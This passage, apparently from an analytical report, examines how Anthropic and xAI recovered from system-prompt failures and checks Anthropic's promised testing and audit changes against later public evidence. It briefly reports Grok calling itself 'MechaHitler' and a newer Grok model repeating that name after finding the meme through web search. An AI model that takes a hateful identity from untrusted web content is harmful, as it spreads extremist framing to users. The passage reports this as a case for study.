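Rollback, or returning to an earlier version, ended Claude Code's length limit after four days, but it works only if the company reverses the right change. For example, reversing the deletion of stored reasoning at the end of March would have left the lower reasoning default in place. Turning off the replies altogether, as xAI did, stops the harm even if the cause is unknown, but it also takes away the service.

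A rollback may not reach everyone at once. Paixão and colleagues found that Claude Code's instructions change from one software release to the next, so people who don't install an update may keep the old prompt. This might explain a user's claim, reported by InfoQ, that instructions to be brief were still present after 20 April. The user may instead have seen other lines that ask for concise answers.

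That user wrote a script to counter five kinds of error and said it improved the agent's work. InfoQ treats this as support for Anthropic's diagnosis of the length limit, but the evidence is weak because the script addressed several problems at once and the user reported no controlled comparison.

Restoring a prompt also doesn't undo what an agent has already done. Code that Claude Code wrote during those four days stayed in users' projects. Grok had called itself "MechaHitler" during its failure, and the name became a meme. A week later, xAI said that when users asked its newer model, Grok 4, for its surname, the model had searched the web and found the meme. According to Willison, xAI then added an instruction not to trust outside sources about Grok's identity.

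### Anthropic's commitments

In its April account, Anthropic promised several changes to how it tests and releases prompts. The best public evidence of what followed is Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*, published on 24 July 2026. By then, Anthropic had removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for newer models such as Claude Opus 5, with "no measurable loss" on its coding evaluations.

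| Commitment | Public evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Run a broad suite for each model after every change to Claude Code's system prompt | Partial: the July article mentions coding evaluations but gives no scores |
| Keep measuring the effect of each line | Unclear: the July article doesn't say how Anthropic chose what to remove |
| Apply model-specific instructions only to the model they target | Supported: the shorter prompt was for newer models |
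| Use waiting periods, broader tests and gradual release for changes that might reduce intelligence | None in the July article |
| Have more employees use the public version | None, since this is internal |
| Make prompt changes easier to review and audit | Anthropic said in April that it had built tools for this, which outsiders can't inspect |
| Explain product decisions in more depth | Supported: the July article gives reasons and examples |

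The finding of no measurable loss rules out only losses large enough for the evaluations to detect. Anthropic had also found no regressions before it released the length limit. For the much larger cut in July, it does not report the number of runs or a margin of error. Coding evaluations may also miss effects such as less helpful explanations. Still, the result is plausible. Anthropic says that some of the old rules conflicted with users' requests and newer models needed fewer of them.

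Outsiders can check prompt changes more easily in Anthropic's chat products than in Claude Code. Anthropic's *System Prompts* publicly archives the prompts for the Claude website and mobile apps, and Willison finds the versions easy to compare. Claude Code's release notes for November 2026 list some changes to what the model is told, such as what to do after a safeguard stops a secondary agent. This practice may not be new, since the notes from around 1 April had already listed a revised tool prompt. However, to see the full text that Claude Code sends to its model, a user has to intercept a request, as Paixão and colleagues did.
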